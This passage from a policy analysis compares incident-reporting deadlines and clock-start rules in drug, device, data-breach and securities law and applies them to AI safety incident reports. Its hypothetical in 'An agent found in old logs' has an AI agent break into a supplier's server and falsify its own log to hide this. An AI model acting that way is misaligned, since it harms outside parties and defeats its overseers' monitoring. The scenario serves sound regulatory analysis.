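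Compliance may be worse than the recorded dates indicate. A company can avoid the 15-day deadline by classing a reaction as less than serious or by giving a later date of receipt, and Andrews reports that the FDA has complained of both in letters to drug makers. These letters are the best evidence of deliberate manipulation in either industry, but they don't show how common it was.

Neither study establishes why most of the late reports were late. Ma and colleagues did not show whether a few drug makers sent most of the late reports, as a few device makers did. If three companies sent most of the late death reports, the cause might simply be bad computer systems at those companies.

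### What the FDA did about late reports

The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug, which ends sales, if the maker fails to report reactions. For devices, its options range from seizing products to criminal prosecution. But it mostly sent letters. Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the drug study, wrote in 2015 that the agency had taken no disciplinary action against companies that missed the deadline.

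Companies have paid very large penalties, but for worse conduct than late reporting. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* describes three manufacturers that paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, in part for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs. Glaxo paid $3 billion to settle a range of charges, including one that it had withheld safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia. A manager deciding whether to send a report on day 15 or day 40 would probably not think of these cases.

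Neither study of late reporting compares reporting before and after a penalty, so nobody can say how much a fine would have sped up reporting. The evidence for inspection is better, though it comes from a single company. Becton Dickinson says an inspection led it to search its records, report what it found and improve its IT and quality systems. The FDA learned of the old faults very late, but without the inspection it might never have learned of them at all.

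Public warnings from a regulator can also speed up reporting. After the FDA issued a warning about the antibiotic telithromycin, the median time from the start of an unexpected reaction to the agency's receiving a report fell from 327.5 days to 16, according to *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*. For varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, it fell from 173 days to 57. These lags include the time before a doctor suspected the drug. Much of the improvement probably came from doctors who now knew what to look for, and better compliance by companies may have contributed little.

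Dhruva and colleagues recommended warning letters backed by proper enforcement, a compulsory notification date on electronic reports, and a public list of the worst offenders. They also wanted the FDA to search insurance claims and health records for problems itself, so that it would depend less on manufacturers. Ma and colleagues wanted patients and doctors to report directly to the FDA. Only about 30,000 of 640,000 drug reports came that way in 2013. Alpert replied that requiring doctors to report would raise awkward questions, such as which of a patient's several doctors should do it and how any of them would know what happened at home.

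All of this requires staff. The FDA's device centre lost about 180 employees in February 2025, though it later took some of them back. Everhart expected the cuts to fall most heavily on the people who monitor devices already on sale, because manufacturers' fees pay for many of the staff who review new devices.

### Clinical trial results

American law sets a much longer deadline for clinical trials, generally giving the organisation responsible a year after collecting its main data to post the results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that 40.9% of 4,209 trials met this deadline and that 63.8% had reported results, whether on time or late.

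The FDA can fine an offender more than $10,000 for each day of delay, but it had not collected any such fine by the time of the study. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in April 2021.

The FDA rarely punished lateness for either trial results or safety reports, so the absence of fines can't by itself explain why trial results were so much later. Habit may explain more of it. DeVito and colleagues found that companies reported trial results on time more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, and that organisations running many trials did so far more often than those running few. A drug company that files thousands of reports a year employs staff just to file them, while a university department that posts results once in five years may have nobody who remembers the rule. AI developers have large legal departments, but a company that files its first critical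 safety incident report in 2027 will have no more practice than the university department.

### Checking every AI report

An authority that receives only a handful of reports can learn little from the percentage that are late. Suppose California gets 12 reports in a year and developers are late as often as device makers, 16% of the time. There is still a 12% chance that all 12 arrive on time. A year with no late reports would therefore be weak evidence that the deadline was working, and one late report would be weak evidence about how other developers behave.

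With so few AI reports, though, officials can examine each one. The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, and spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 170 people full time. One investigator could spend two weeks on each of 12 AI reports and finish in less than six months. That would allow time to compare the developer's stated discovery date with its internal messages and logs, which could reveal that the company had moved the date.

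California's form doesn't ask for the discovery date, which makes it harder than necessary to tell whether a report is late. Adding the question would take almost no effort, and a lawyer would be reluctant to sign a false answer because it would be a false statement to the state. The state would also have to insist on an answer. About one in six device reports lacked a usable date, and some of the invalid dates implied that the FDA had received the report before the manufacturer knew of the event.

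Publishing a list of companies that report late would be harder. It might work well on device makers, since hospitals can choose another brand of pump. But AI incident reports are confidential, and with so few large developers, even an anonymous count of late reports could identify the company.

Auditing the reports that arrive would also miss the incidents that nobody reported. Somebody discovered Becton Dickinson's backlog by examining service records, and an AI authority would similarly need to sample the logs of developers that had filed nothing, and know what to look for in them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* finds it unclear how well the existing reporting system captures problems even with medical devices that use AI, of which the FDA had authorised 950 by August 2024. A broken pump usually stops or sounds an alarm, but an agent that has entered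 the wrong server may leave only a log of a successfully completed task.

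## When does the clock start? Evidence from data-breach law

Researchers could measure how late device makers reported only because each company told the FDA when it had learned of the event. A company that can choose that date can appear to report on time without filing any sooner. Data-breach law is useful for studying this problem because a company that finds an intruder in its computers is in much the same position as a developer that finds its agent in someone else's computers. Breach laws also start the clock in several ways.

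### Four days can end as late as thirty

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours to tell its privacy regulator after becoming aware of a breach of personal data. In Australia, a company that suspects a breach has 30 days to assess it, as Computer Weekly explains, and must give notice as soon as practicable once it believes one occurred. Under the health-privacy law HIPAA, American health providers and insurers must give notice no later than 60 days after discovering a breach. American states' breach laws vary, and some don't specify a number of days.

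| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Becoming aware of the breach | 72 hours |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Suspicion, then belief | 30 days to assess a suspicion; after that, as soon as practicable |
| HIPAA | The first day on which the organisation knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence | 60 days |
| Florida | Determining that a breach occurred, or having reason to believe so | 30 days |
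| Texas | Determining that a breach occurred | 60 days to tell the people affected; 30 to tell the Attorney General of a larger breach |
| Illinois | Discovery | No fixed number; "without unreasonable delay" |
| SEC rule on cyber incidents | Determining that the incident is material to investors | Four business days |

Suppose a technician at a listed company notices strange traffic on a Monday, day 0. By day 6 the security team has good reason to believe that somebody copied customer records. The lawyers determine on day 20 that a breach occurred, and on day 30 the managers decide that it is material. Florida's 30-day deadline runs from the reason to believe, so it falls on day 36. The SEC's deadline of four business days runs from the finding of materiality and also falls on day 36. Texas would let the company wait until day 80 to tell its customers. Under the GDPR the report is due on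 day 9, or on day 3 if the technician's observation was enough to start the clock.

Florida's wording resembles the two-part trigger in New York's RAISE Act. If a court let a New York developer start the clock at its own determination that an incident had occurred, the RAISE Act would work like the Texas law. HIPAA gives a company the least room to delay the start of the clock, because it treats the organisation as knowing of a breach once any employee or agent knows, unless that person committed the breach.

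### When a company counts as aware

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considers a company aware of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, 2023). The company may first investigate briefly, and it does not count as aware during that time. But under the GDPR, it should also have the means to establish quickly whether a breach has taken place, so it can't use its own poor monitoring to justify a delay.

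In *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, Tavares, a member of the public, identified weak points in the guidelines by asking what a "short" period was and whether a company had to provide evidence of when it became aware or could simply name a day. A company that takes two days to check a report and one that takes two weeks can both call that time a preliminary investigation.

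JD Supra's *5 Key Takeaways From the EDPB's Final* warns companies that they probably can't gain time by assessing how much harm a breach might do, because the board's guidance says that notice need not wait for a full risk assessment.

In Australia, the regulator is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). Veronica Scott, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, reads its position as requiring notice as soon as any staff member becomes aware of a suspected breach that is likely to cause serious harm, even if the privacy team has yet to act. Mallesons' *Act on your suspicions* says that the regulator often expects notice within one or two days of a company forming the belief that such a breach has occurred. This is less strict than it sounds, because the company has a 30-day assessment period in which to form that belief. According to iTnews' *OAIC finds 'multiple' Australian companies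 downplaying data breaches*, the regulator increasingly saw assessments that took much longer than 30 days, followed by further long delays before the company told the people affected.

Two anonymised cases in the OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report January to June 2024* (2024) show how much depends on the company's own judgement. In one, intruders had been in a cloud provider's systems for four days, and nobody could say what they had taken. The provider's client knew what it had stored there, and within two days it notified the regulator and about 80 people. Six months of forensic work added only two people to that number. In the other, a company paid a ransom, accepted the attackers' assurance that they had destroyed the stolen data, and told the regulator that it didn't think a reportable breach had occurred. The regulator considers such an assurance close to worthless, but if the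 clock starts only when a company believes a reportable breach has occurred, it never starts for a company that persuades itself otherwise.

### Twitter's four days

A Twitter bug led to an unusually well-documented dispute over when the clock started. If somebody with a protected account changed their email address in the Android app, their posts became public. Twitter introduced the bug in November 2014 and did not learn of it until late December 2018, through a programme that invites outsiders to report flaws. It identified 88,726 affected users in Europe but believed there were others it could not trace because it no longer had the logs.

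Twitter's Irish company, which was legally responsible for European users' data, notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission of a data breach on 8 January 2019. Whether the notice was on time depended on which of five events had started the 72-hour notification period.

| Date | Event | Report due | Filing of 8 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December | An outside contractor receives the bug report | 29 December | 10 days late |
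| 29 December | The contractor passes its assessment to Twitter Inc. in the United States | 1 January | 7 days late |
| 2 January | Twitter Inc. starts a security review | 5 January | 3 days late |
| 3 January | Twitter Inc. judges that this may be a personal data breach | 6 January | 2 days late |
| 7 January | The Irish company learns of it | 10 January | On time |

The Irish company argued that the clock started on 7 January. It hadn't heard about the breach earlier because staff at Twitter Inc. opened an incident ticket on 4 January but forgot to add the Irish company's data protection officer. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision exercising corrective powers made under the Data Protection Act 2018* (2021) accepted that the Irish company first knew on 7 January but held that it ought to have known by 3 January at the latest, because otherwise a company could postpone its own deadline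 by hiring a contractor that was slow to report breaches. Twitter explained the gap between 29 December and 2 January by saying that three of those four days were holidays. The commission rejected this explanation because Twitter's service also runs on weekends.

Lawyers call this constructive awareness. Inside Privacy's *Twitter Fine* explains that the commission considered the company's ability to become aware when deciding when it had become aware. The EDPB told the commission to increase its original fine, and the final amount was $500,000 (about €450,000). An Irish court later confirmed the decision, according to Hayes Solicitors' *The clock is ticking*.

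The commission found a second violation that matters at least as much for AI. The GDPR requires a company to document each breach well enough for the regulator to check whether it reported on time. Twitter's main record did not explain what had delayed news of the breach, and the commission had to ask repeatedly to establish the sequence of events. The decisive date came from Twitter itself, which was less careful than a company planning to dispute the date would have been. Twitter had written on its first form that it did not appreciate the problem's severity until 3 January.

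The delay appears to have been careless, and the commission treated it as negligence. Even so, the commission took 23 months to establish that the report was two days late. With any of the five possible start dates, Twitter would have faced no penalty for the four years in which it didn't notice the bug.

### How long companies take to give notice

Britain kept the 72-hour rule after leaving the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *More than one third of personal data breaches reported late to ICO* found that 37% of the 32,541 breaches notified to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) since 2019 had missed the deadline, and that the ICO had issued no fines for lateness in that time. An earlier disclosure showed 7,340 late notices, also with no enforcement. Mishcon de Reya noted that the ICO was more inclined to complain about unnecessary notices.

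ICO figures for the first nine months of 2024 give more detail.

| Time from discovery to report | Reports | Share | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 24 hours | 1,320 | 15% | 1,320 |
| 24 to 72 hours | 4,558 | 51% | 2,279 |
| 72 hours to one week | 1,744 | 20% | 436 |
| More than one week | 1,269 | 14% | n/a |

Reports arrived fastest on the second and third days, and the daily rate then fell by about four-fifths. This pattern fits bunching before a deadline, but it would also appear if companies needed two days to write a report. The time bands are too wide to show whether filings were concentrated in the last few hours.

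The way the ICO records discovery times would hide part of any pile-up. The ICO's *Incidents reported to us and what you can do to stay secure* (2024) explains that if a company gives the date on which it discovered a breach but not the time, the case handler enters midnight. If a company discovers a breach at 3 p.m. on Monday, reports it at 10 a.m. on Thursday and gives only the date of discovery, it has taken 67 hours, but the ICO's system records 82 and labels the report late. The true share of late reports is therefore probably somewhat below 37%. The figures also omit some of the larger and more serious breaches, which the ICO moves to a separate system.

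Companies seem to have reported breaches much faster after the 72-hour rule took effect in May 2018. The security firm Redscan obtained data on 182 reports from the preceding financial year. Computer Weekly reported that those businesses had taken three weeks on average from discovery to report, and that fewer than a quarter had reported within 72 hours. Under the new rule, 63% did. The deadline probably explains some of the improvement, but the two groups differ, since most British companies had no duty to report before 2018 and the 182 earlier reports are very few compared with the thousands that came later. Some of the improvement may also have come from companies recording later discovery dates, because the rule gave them a strong reason, which they had not had before, to be careful about which day they chose.

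Australia's regulator, the OAIC, avoids part of this problem by measuring from the day a company became aware of the incident, even if the company took weeks to decide that the law required a notice. Its *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025) shows that 52% of notices in that period arrived in under ten days by this measure, so most companies evidently didn't use the full 30 days they had for an assessment. In Britain, about two-thirds reported within three days, which is consistent with a short deadline bringing faster reports, although the two countries' laws cover different breaches.

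Government agencies were much slower. In the first half of 2024 they sent 63 notices, 78% of them more than 30 days after becoming aware of the incident. In the Medicare case, by comparison, OpenAI wrote to Services Australia after 29 days. The regulator blamed some of the agencies' delay on business units that knew of an incident but didn't tell the team that handles breaches. These agencies had no product launch to protect, so their delay was probably not strategic.

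The Australian lags also vary without any change in the law. Scott noted that the share of notices sent within ten days fell in late 2024, while Sparke Helmore's *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard* describes a rise in the first half of 2025. A researcher who compared only the periods just before and after a new deadline could mistake such a swing for the deadline's effect. The OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* (2026) reports that the regulator received a record 1,205 notices in 2025. That would be enough to look for a spike at day 30 if the regulator published each lag in days.

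### American records and the missing study

The US Department of Health and Human Services publishes a list of health-data breaches affecting 500 or more people. The list gives the date each organisation submitted its report but not the date it discovered the breach, so researchers cannot use it to check whether reports bunch at 60 days. Reports of smaller breaches would not help, because an organisation must tell patients within 60 days of discovery but can wait until 60 days after the end of the year to tell the department. An organisation that discovers a breach of 499 records on 2 January 2026 has until 1 March 2027 to report it to the department.

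The department has punished lateness where the dates were clear. In 2017 Presence Health, a hospital network in Illinois, paid $475,000 to settle a case over missing paper records. It had discovered the loss in October 2013 and told the department 101 days later. The report was 41 days late by the network's own date, so neither side needed to argue about what "discovery" meant.

State attorneys general have better data. Maine's, for example, publishes the date each company says it discovered the breach and the date it notified residents. Several states have also changed their deadlines, which should allow a before-and-after comparison. Washington cut its limit from 45 days to 30 in 2020, Texas halved the time companies have to notify its Attorney General in 2023, and New York and California, which previously had no fixed limit, have since added 30-day limits.

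There appears to be no sound study of how these changes affected the lag. One would be hard to do because a company with customers in all 50 states tends to follow the strictest deadline. If New York's limit also speeds up notices in Ohio, comparing the two states will show no effect. A researcher would have to focus on local companies, and would still depend on the discovery dates those companies chose to report.

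### Deciding that an incident is material

The SEC's rule on cyber incidents, in force since December 2023, gives the company more control over the start than any other law in the table, because the clock starts when the company itself determines that an incident is material. To limit stalling, the SEC required companies to make that determination "without unreasonable delay after discovery". When it adopted the rule, it said a board committee would violate this requirement by deliberately postponing its meeting beyond the time its members normally need to gather.

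Some of the first companies to use the rule filed earlier than they had to. Microsoft detected Russian state hackers in its email system on 12 January 2024 and filed on 19 January, the fourth business day, although it said it had not yet decided whether the attack was material. Many companies did something similar, so in May 2024 a senior SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to use a different heading for incidents they had found immaterial or had not yet assessed, so that investors could tell which ones were material.

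Companies may have filed early because they feared the SEC would second-guess a slow determination, or because they wanted to speak before the hackers did. Their early filing is weak evidence that companies in general don't abuse the materiality trigger. A company that never decides an incident is material never files, so it is never counted as late. Similarly, AI incidents may be scarce in securities filings because few were material or because companies never decided that they were.

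A company may report the same attack months apart under two rules with different triggers. Hackers disabled Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, on 21 February 2024. Its parent, UnitedHealth, told investors the next day. Pharmacies across the country couldn't process prescriptions, so the company could hardly deny that the attack mattered. Working out whose records the hackers had taken was much slower, and Change reported the breach to the health department on 19 July, 149 days after the attack. If the 60 days began with the attack, that report was due on 21 April. A trigger that a company can postpone therefore does little harm when everyone can see the effects, but intrusions by AI agents have mostly been invisible until somebody read a log.

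The SEC's rule also allows a company to delay disclosure if the US Attorney General finds that disclosing would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can allow 30 days, with extensions. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied records of its customers' calls and texts. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T filed on 12 July, 84 days after it learned of the claim. This kind of exception produces a dated decision by someone outside the company, which the EU code's "exceptional circumstances" clause does not.

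### Two rules in progress

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach from 72 hours to 96, and requiring notice only of breaches likely to create a high risk for the people affected. The proposal is separate from the AI amendments that took effect in July 2026, and the 72-hour deadline still applies.

The extra day would matter less than the higher risk threshold. Twitter's report would still have been a day late under a 96-hour limit starting on 3 January. But under the higher threshold, a company could also take time to decide whether the risk was high before accepting that the law requires a notice.

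In the United States, the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, known as CIRCIA, still has no final rule. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final one. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (September 2026) suggested that the final rule might appear that month, but CISA did not send it to the White House for review until 1 October. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a note by the law firm Wiley, described the review as a last chance for companies to lobby. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

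Once CISA's rule takes effect, operators in fields such as energy and health care will have 72 hours to report a serious incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred. In its 2024 proposal, CISA explained that a company might need some preliminary analysis to form a reasonable belief, but that this should normally take hours rather than days, and that technical specialists, rather than executives, would usually form that belief. New York and Illinois use nearly the same phrase in their AI laws without any such explanation. Their officials could use CISA's reading, though no court would have to follow it.

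CIRCIA could also help check developers' dates. If an agent breaks into a power company in 2028 and the company reports it, the government will have a date that the developer didn't choose.

### An agent found in old logs

Suppose that on 2 March 2027 an AI agent doing routine work at a developer gets into a supplier's server and falsifies its own log to hide this. A monitoring program flags the run the same day, along with thousands of others, and nobody reads the flag. On 1 June an engineer searching old logs finds the flag. On 4 June the security team confirms what the agent did, and on 21 June the lawyers conclude that the law requires a report. Assume that the incident is reportable under all four rules below, and that in Europe it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.

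| Rule | Due if the clock starts on 1 June | On 4 June | On 21 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 72 hours | 4 June | 7 June | Hard to defend |
| New York, 72 hours | 4 June | 7 June | 24 June |
| EU code, 5 days | 6 June | 9 June | Hard to defend |
| California, 15 days | 16 June | 19 June | 6 July |

If California's officials count from the engineer's discovery, the report is due on 16 June. That is eight days before the latest deadline a New York developer could argue for, even though New York's window is one-fifth as long. A start date of 21 June is hard to defend in Illinois and under the EU code, because neither trigger depends on the lawyers' conclusion. Under CISA's reading of reasonable belief, the clock would start on 4 June, or possibly on 1 June if the log was clear enough for the engineer to understand alone.

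It is harder to say whether the clock could have started on 2 March. The developer owned the monitoring program, and a regulator might say that the company ought to have known, as Ireland's regulator said of Twitter. But in Twitter's case a person had read the bug report and judged it serious. If an unread flag counts as awareness, the Illinois report was due on 5 March. That rule would discourage companies from searching old logs, as fines for Becton Dickinson's backlog might have done, and would give developers a reason to set their monitors to flag less.

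A fairer rule would start the clock when anyone working for the developer, including a contractor, reads evidence that would give a competent specialist a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The authority could treat three months of unread flags as a separate monitoring failure with its own penalty. The authority would also need a record of every step, as the GDPR requires, including when the program raised the flag and who first opened it. The developer's systems will usually have stored these details already, and they are harder to alter than a lawyer's recollection of when the company discovered the incident.

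Even this rule has a gap, because models now do some of the reading. OpenAI has its models search past runs for incidents. Suppose a model writes an accurate summary of the intrusion on 1 June, but no employee opens it until 20 June. Under a rule that depends on a person's knowledge, the clock starts on 20 June. None of the AI laws addresses this. A developer that wanted more time could assign fewer people to the queue of summaries and still file every report on time. A legislature could prevent that by limiting how long a serious finding by a model may wait for a human to read it, perhaps to two or three days.

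## Does a shorter deadline make reports worse or overload the regulator?

If the law firmly fixes when the clock starts, a 72-hour limit leaves a company less time to report. The company may then send a thinner or less accurate report, and an authority that receives many hurried reports may overlook an important one. Nobody has tested either effect on AI incidents. The best evidence on report quality comes from American companies' filings, whose deadlines the SEC shortened in the 2000s, and the best evidence on overload comes from privacy and drug regulators.

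### Annual reports after the cuts

Until 2003, listed American companies had 90 days after their financial year ended to file their annual report, Form 10-K. The SEC then shortened the deadline for all but the smallest companies, measuring size by the value of the shares that outside investors held.

| Shares held by outside investors | Original deadline | Years ending from December 2003 | Years ending from December 2006 |
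|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $75 million | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| $75 million to $700 million | 90 days | 75 days | 75 days |
| $700 million or more | 90 days | 75 days | 60 days |

Companies had warned that accuracy would suffer. When the SEC first proposed 60 days, the American Society of Corporate Secretaries surveyed its members. Almost half of those who replied said they might have to close their accounts early and rely on estimates, compared with about 14% at the time. The society asked for at least 70 days, and mid-sized companies ended up with 75. (This was the same society that later, under a new name, thought two days enough for fund managers' reports.)

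A shorter deadline appears to have made smaller companies' annual reports less useful to investors. Doyle and Magilke (2013), in *Decision Usefulness and Accelerated Filing Deadlines*, measured how far share prices moved when a company filed its annual report. A larger movement suggests that investors learned more from the report. For smaller companies, the reaction fell significantly when the deadline went from 90 days to 75. For larger companies, it didn't change when the deadline went to 75 days, and it rose significantly when the deadline went to 60. The rise doesn't prove that the larger companies' reports were better, because investors had also had less time to learn the same news elsewhere. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the shorter deadline made those reports much worse.

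In *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied how reliably reported profits reflected a company's performance. Reliability fell only where the new deadline reduced the number of days between the end of the year and the auditor's report. For example, a company whose auditor already finished by day 70 saw no decline when the limit moved to day 75. Among affected companies, reliability fell more at the smaller ones, and more after the first deadline cut than after the second. Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners, who said time pressure made it harder to check complex valuations, such as those of pensions and goodwill, and to settle disputed corrections.

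Companies also had to start reporting on their internal financial controls at about this time, which gave auditors more work and could also explain these results. *Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* separates the effects of the two changes by dating each accounting error to the period in which it began. New errors became more likely at mid-sized companies just after the deadline fell to 75 days, but not at large ones. That makes the deadline a more likely cause than the new reporting requirement.

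Companies mostly met the shorter deadlines. *Did Accelerated Filing Requirements and SOX Section 404 Affect the Timeliness* reports no change in how often they filed late. But about half of the companies that disclosed weak internal controls filed late, which suggests that the state of a company's records mattered more than the length of the deadline.

A company that can't file its annual report on time must send the SEC a short notice explaining why. Share prices fell by 1.44% on average when the notice gave no meaningful explanation. Investors reacted less badly to the annual report of a company with weak controls if it had sent a notice first. The state AI laws don't provide for such a notice. A developer that has lost access to its own logs could use one, and the authority would then have a dated reason for the delay.

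The shorter deadline also affected companies that it didn't cover. *Unexpected Consequences* examines the smallest companies, which kept their 90-day deadline. Their audits took longer if their auditor had many clients under the new deadline, presumably because the auditor served those clients first. AI developers share specialists too. METR has investigated incidents and evaluated models for several companies. If two large developers needed its help in the same 72 hours, a third company's work would have to wait.

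Large AI developers look more like the large companies in these studies than the small ones, since the state laws penalize only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. But incident reports are harder to prepare for. A company knows a year ahead when its annual report is due and can hire people for it, while an incident may happen without warning. The cut would also be much larger, because going from 15 days to 72 hours removes four-fifths of the time, while going from 90 days to 75 removes a sixth. If AI reports follow the pattern seen at the first cut in annual report deadlines, those from early 2027 will be the worst.

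### Event reports with less detail

Form 8-K is a closer comparison than annual reports, which are long and need an audit. Companies use it to report significant events, and since 2004 it has been due within four business days. In *Consequences of Prescribed Disclosure Timeliness*, Watkins compared reports for which the new deadline was likely to be tight with reports for which it wasn't. After the change, the hurried reports left investors less equally informed and more inclined to disagree about what the news meant, apparently because companies gave less detail.

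This is the best evidence that a short deadline makes an incident report worse, and it should worry anyone who wants a single 72-hour report. The problem it shows is missing detail, though, which is easier to fix than a false statement. Unlike an ordinary investor, an official can call the developer and ask for more.

Watkins also compares reports on the day they are filed, when a reader of a four-day report naturally knows less than a reader of a 15-day report. It is more useful for an authority to compare what it knows on day 15 under each rule. If the developer sends a thin report on day 3 and corrects it on day 10, the authority may know just as much on day 15 and will have had 12 days to warn somebody. But California and New York let the developer decide whether to amend a report, so under their laws the correction might never arrive.

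The audit partners said they had trouble with valuations that rest on judgement. In an AI incident, identifying the root cause and the model's apparent reasons for acting also requires judgement. The date, the system affected and a contact name require little, so a first report limited to such facts should lose hardly any accuracy to a short deadline.

### What Britain's privacy regulator did with 14,000 notices

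The Information Commissioner's Office received about 3,300 data breach notices in the year from April 2017. It received about 14,000 between 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and 1 May 2019.

Most of these notices led to no further action. The regulator closed more than 12,000 cases in that time. It required the organisation to act in about 17.5% of them, and fewer than 0.5% ended in a fine or a formal improvement plan. Some of the other notices were still useful, since many organisations had probably fixed the problem before reporting it, but officials had to read them all.

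In September 2018 James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner, said that the regulator's breach line was taking about 500 calls a week. In about a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an official that the breach didn't need to be reported. Dipple-Johnstone complained that organisations were over-reporting because they wanted to be transparent, wanted to protect themselves, or thought they had to report everything. He also complained of incomplete reports.

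A similar phone line would be cheap for the AI authorities to run and could answer many questions about what counts as a critical safety incident. Developers might hesitate to use it, because a call on 3 March about a suspicious log is good evidence that the company knew something on that date. An authority could promise not to treat the call itself as the start of the reporting window, but it would then lose a useful check on the developer's dates.

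The surge in British breach notices can't be attributed to the short deadline alone. For most organisations the duty to report was also new, so the number would have jumped even with a 60-day window. Britain now receives about four times as many notices per person as Australia, which allows 30 days to assess a breach. But Australia requires notice only of breaches likely to cause serious harm, and exempts most small businesses. These narrower rules probably explain most of the gap.

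A short deadline should still add some precautionary reports, though probably few under the narrow American definition of a critical safety incident.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Regulators may also face deadlines, which can make their decisions worse. Until 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return the agency accepted target review times of six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later ten, for most others.

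Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn argued in 2008 that the targets had led to hasty approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) revisited the question with a longer run of data, and first showed that the deadlines changed the timing of approvals. Once the six-month target existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month 6 as in month 4, and the rate fell nearly twelvefold by month 8. Before the target, the approval rate in month 6 had been relatively low.

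They then compared how 337 drugs fared after going on sale. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. The second figure is decent evidence that near-deadline approvals were riskier, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 32, so it is a poor guide to how much riskier they were.

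Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm came from the last steps of a review, when officials settle the label's wording and consult outside experts. In 2003, FDA staff told government inspectors that they rushed to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadline system were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. Committee reviews may have been even rarer just before a deadline, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

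FDA officials disputed the 2008 findings as soon as they appeared. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, concluded that most easily measured facts about a drug's review don't predict later safety problems. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how often they received black-box warnings. Clark Nardinelli, one of the officials who wrote the 2008 reply, is an author of both papers, so neither is independent of that reply, though both could still be right.

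The comparison of eras doesn't contradict Carpenter's result, because the fees may have made the average review better while the deadline made some reviews worse. A more serious objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review. If the drugs still under review near the deadline tend to be the ones that worried the FDA most, they would have more safety problems later even if nobody had hurried. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for a drug's novelty, its priority status and the disease it treats, and matched similar drugs, but they couldn't measure how uneasy the reviewers were. A separate analysis of new medicines also found that safety events were about 1.9 times as frequent among those approved near a deadline, and less than half as frequent among those reviewed in under 200 days. A quick review therefore isn't dangerous in itself. The simplest drugs may be both quick to review and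 safe.

### The December rush

Officials hurry even when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and just before national holidays. December accounted for 15% of American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 21% in their sample from Europe and Asia, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year.

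Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The European result is statistically significant, but the American one falls just short of significance when the comparison is limited to drugs for the same disease in the same year. The December drugs weren't more novel, and companies hadn't timed their applications so that decisions would be due that month. The effect also remained after adjusting for the size of the American market, which matters because drugs taken by more people attract more reports.

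On overload, they found that decisions were worse when more of them were made in one month. In years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, each drug approved in December had about 10% more adverse reports in the United States, with a similar result in Europe.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed drug approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure starts from 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse event reports for an ordinary drug. A 20% increase adds about 18,500 reports, 7.6% of which involve a death. This calculation assumes that the drug caused every such death, which a report can't establish. It also leaves out patients helped by faster approval, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the rush could do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious.

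An AI authority that must act on a report within a fixed time may also rush to close reports before the deadline. The seven-day limit for authorities in Article 73 of the EU AI Act is a sensible way to keep reports from going unread, but for an official with 20 reports open on the seventh day, the easiest measure is to close them. For drugs, Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which officials look again at approvals from a busy period before they become final. For incident reports, a second official could reread, a month later, whatever the authority closed on the last permitted day. The time limit could also apply only to acknowledging a report and deciding whether it is urgent, leaving the harder judgement without a fixed deadline.

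### Who will read the AI reports

The EU's AI Office has the largest staff of the authorities that receive AI incident reports. It had more than 125 people in 2025, but they also worked on research, policy and the rest of the AI Act. New York has its new registration portal, while California relies on an emergency agency that mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. There appears to be no public count of the state officials who will read these reports.

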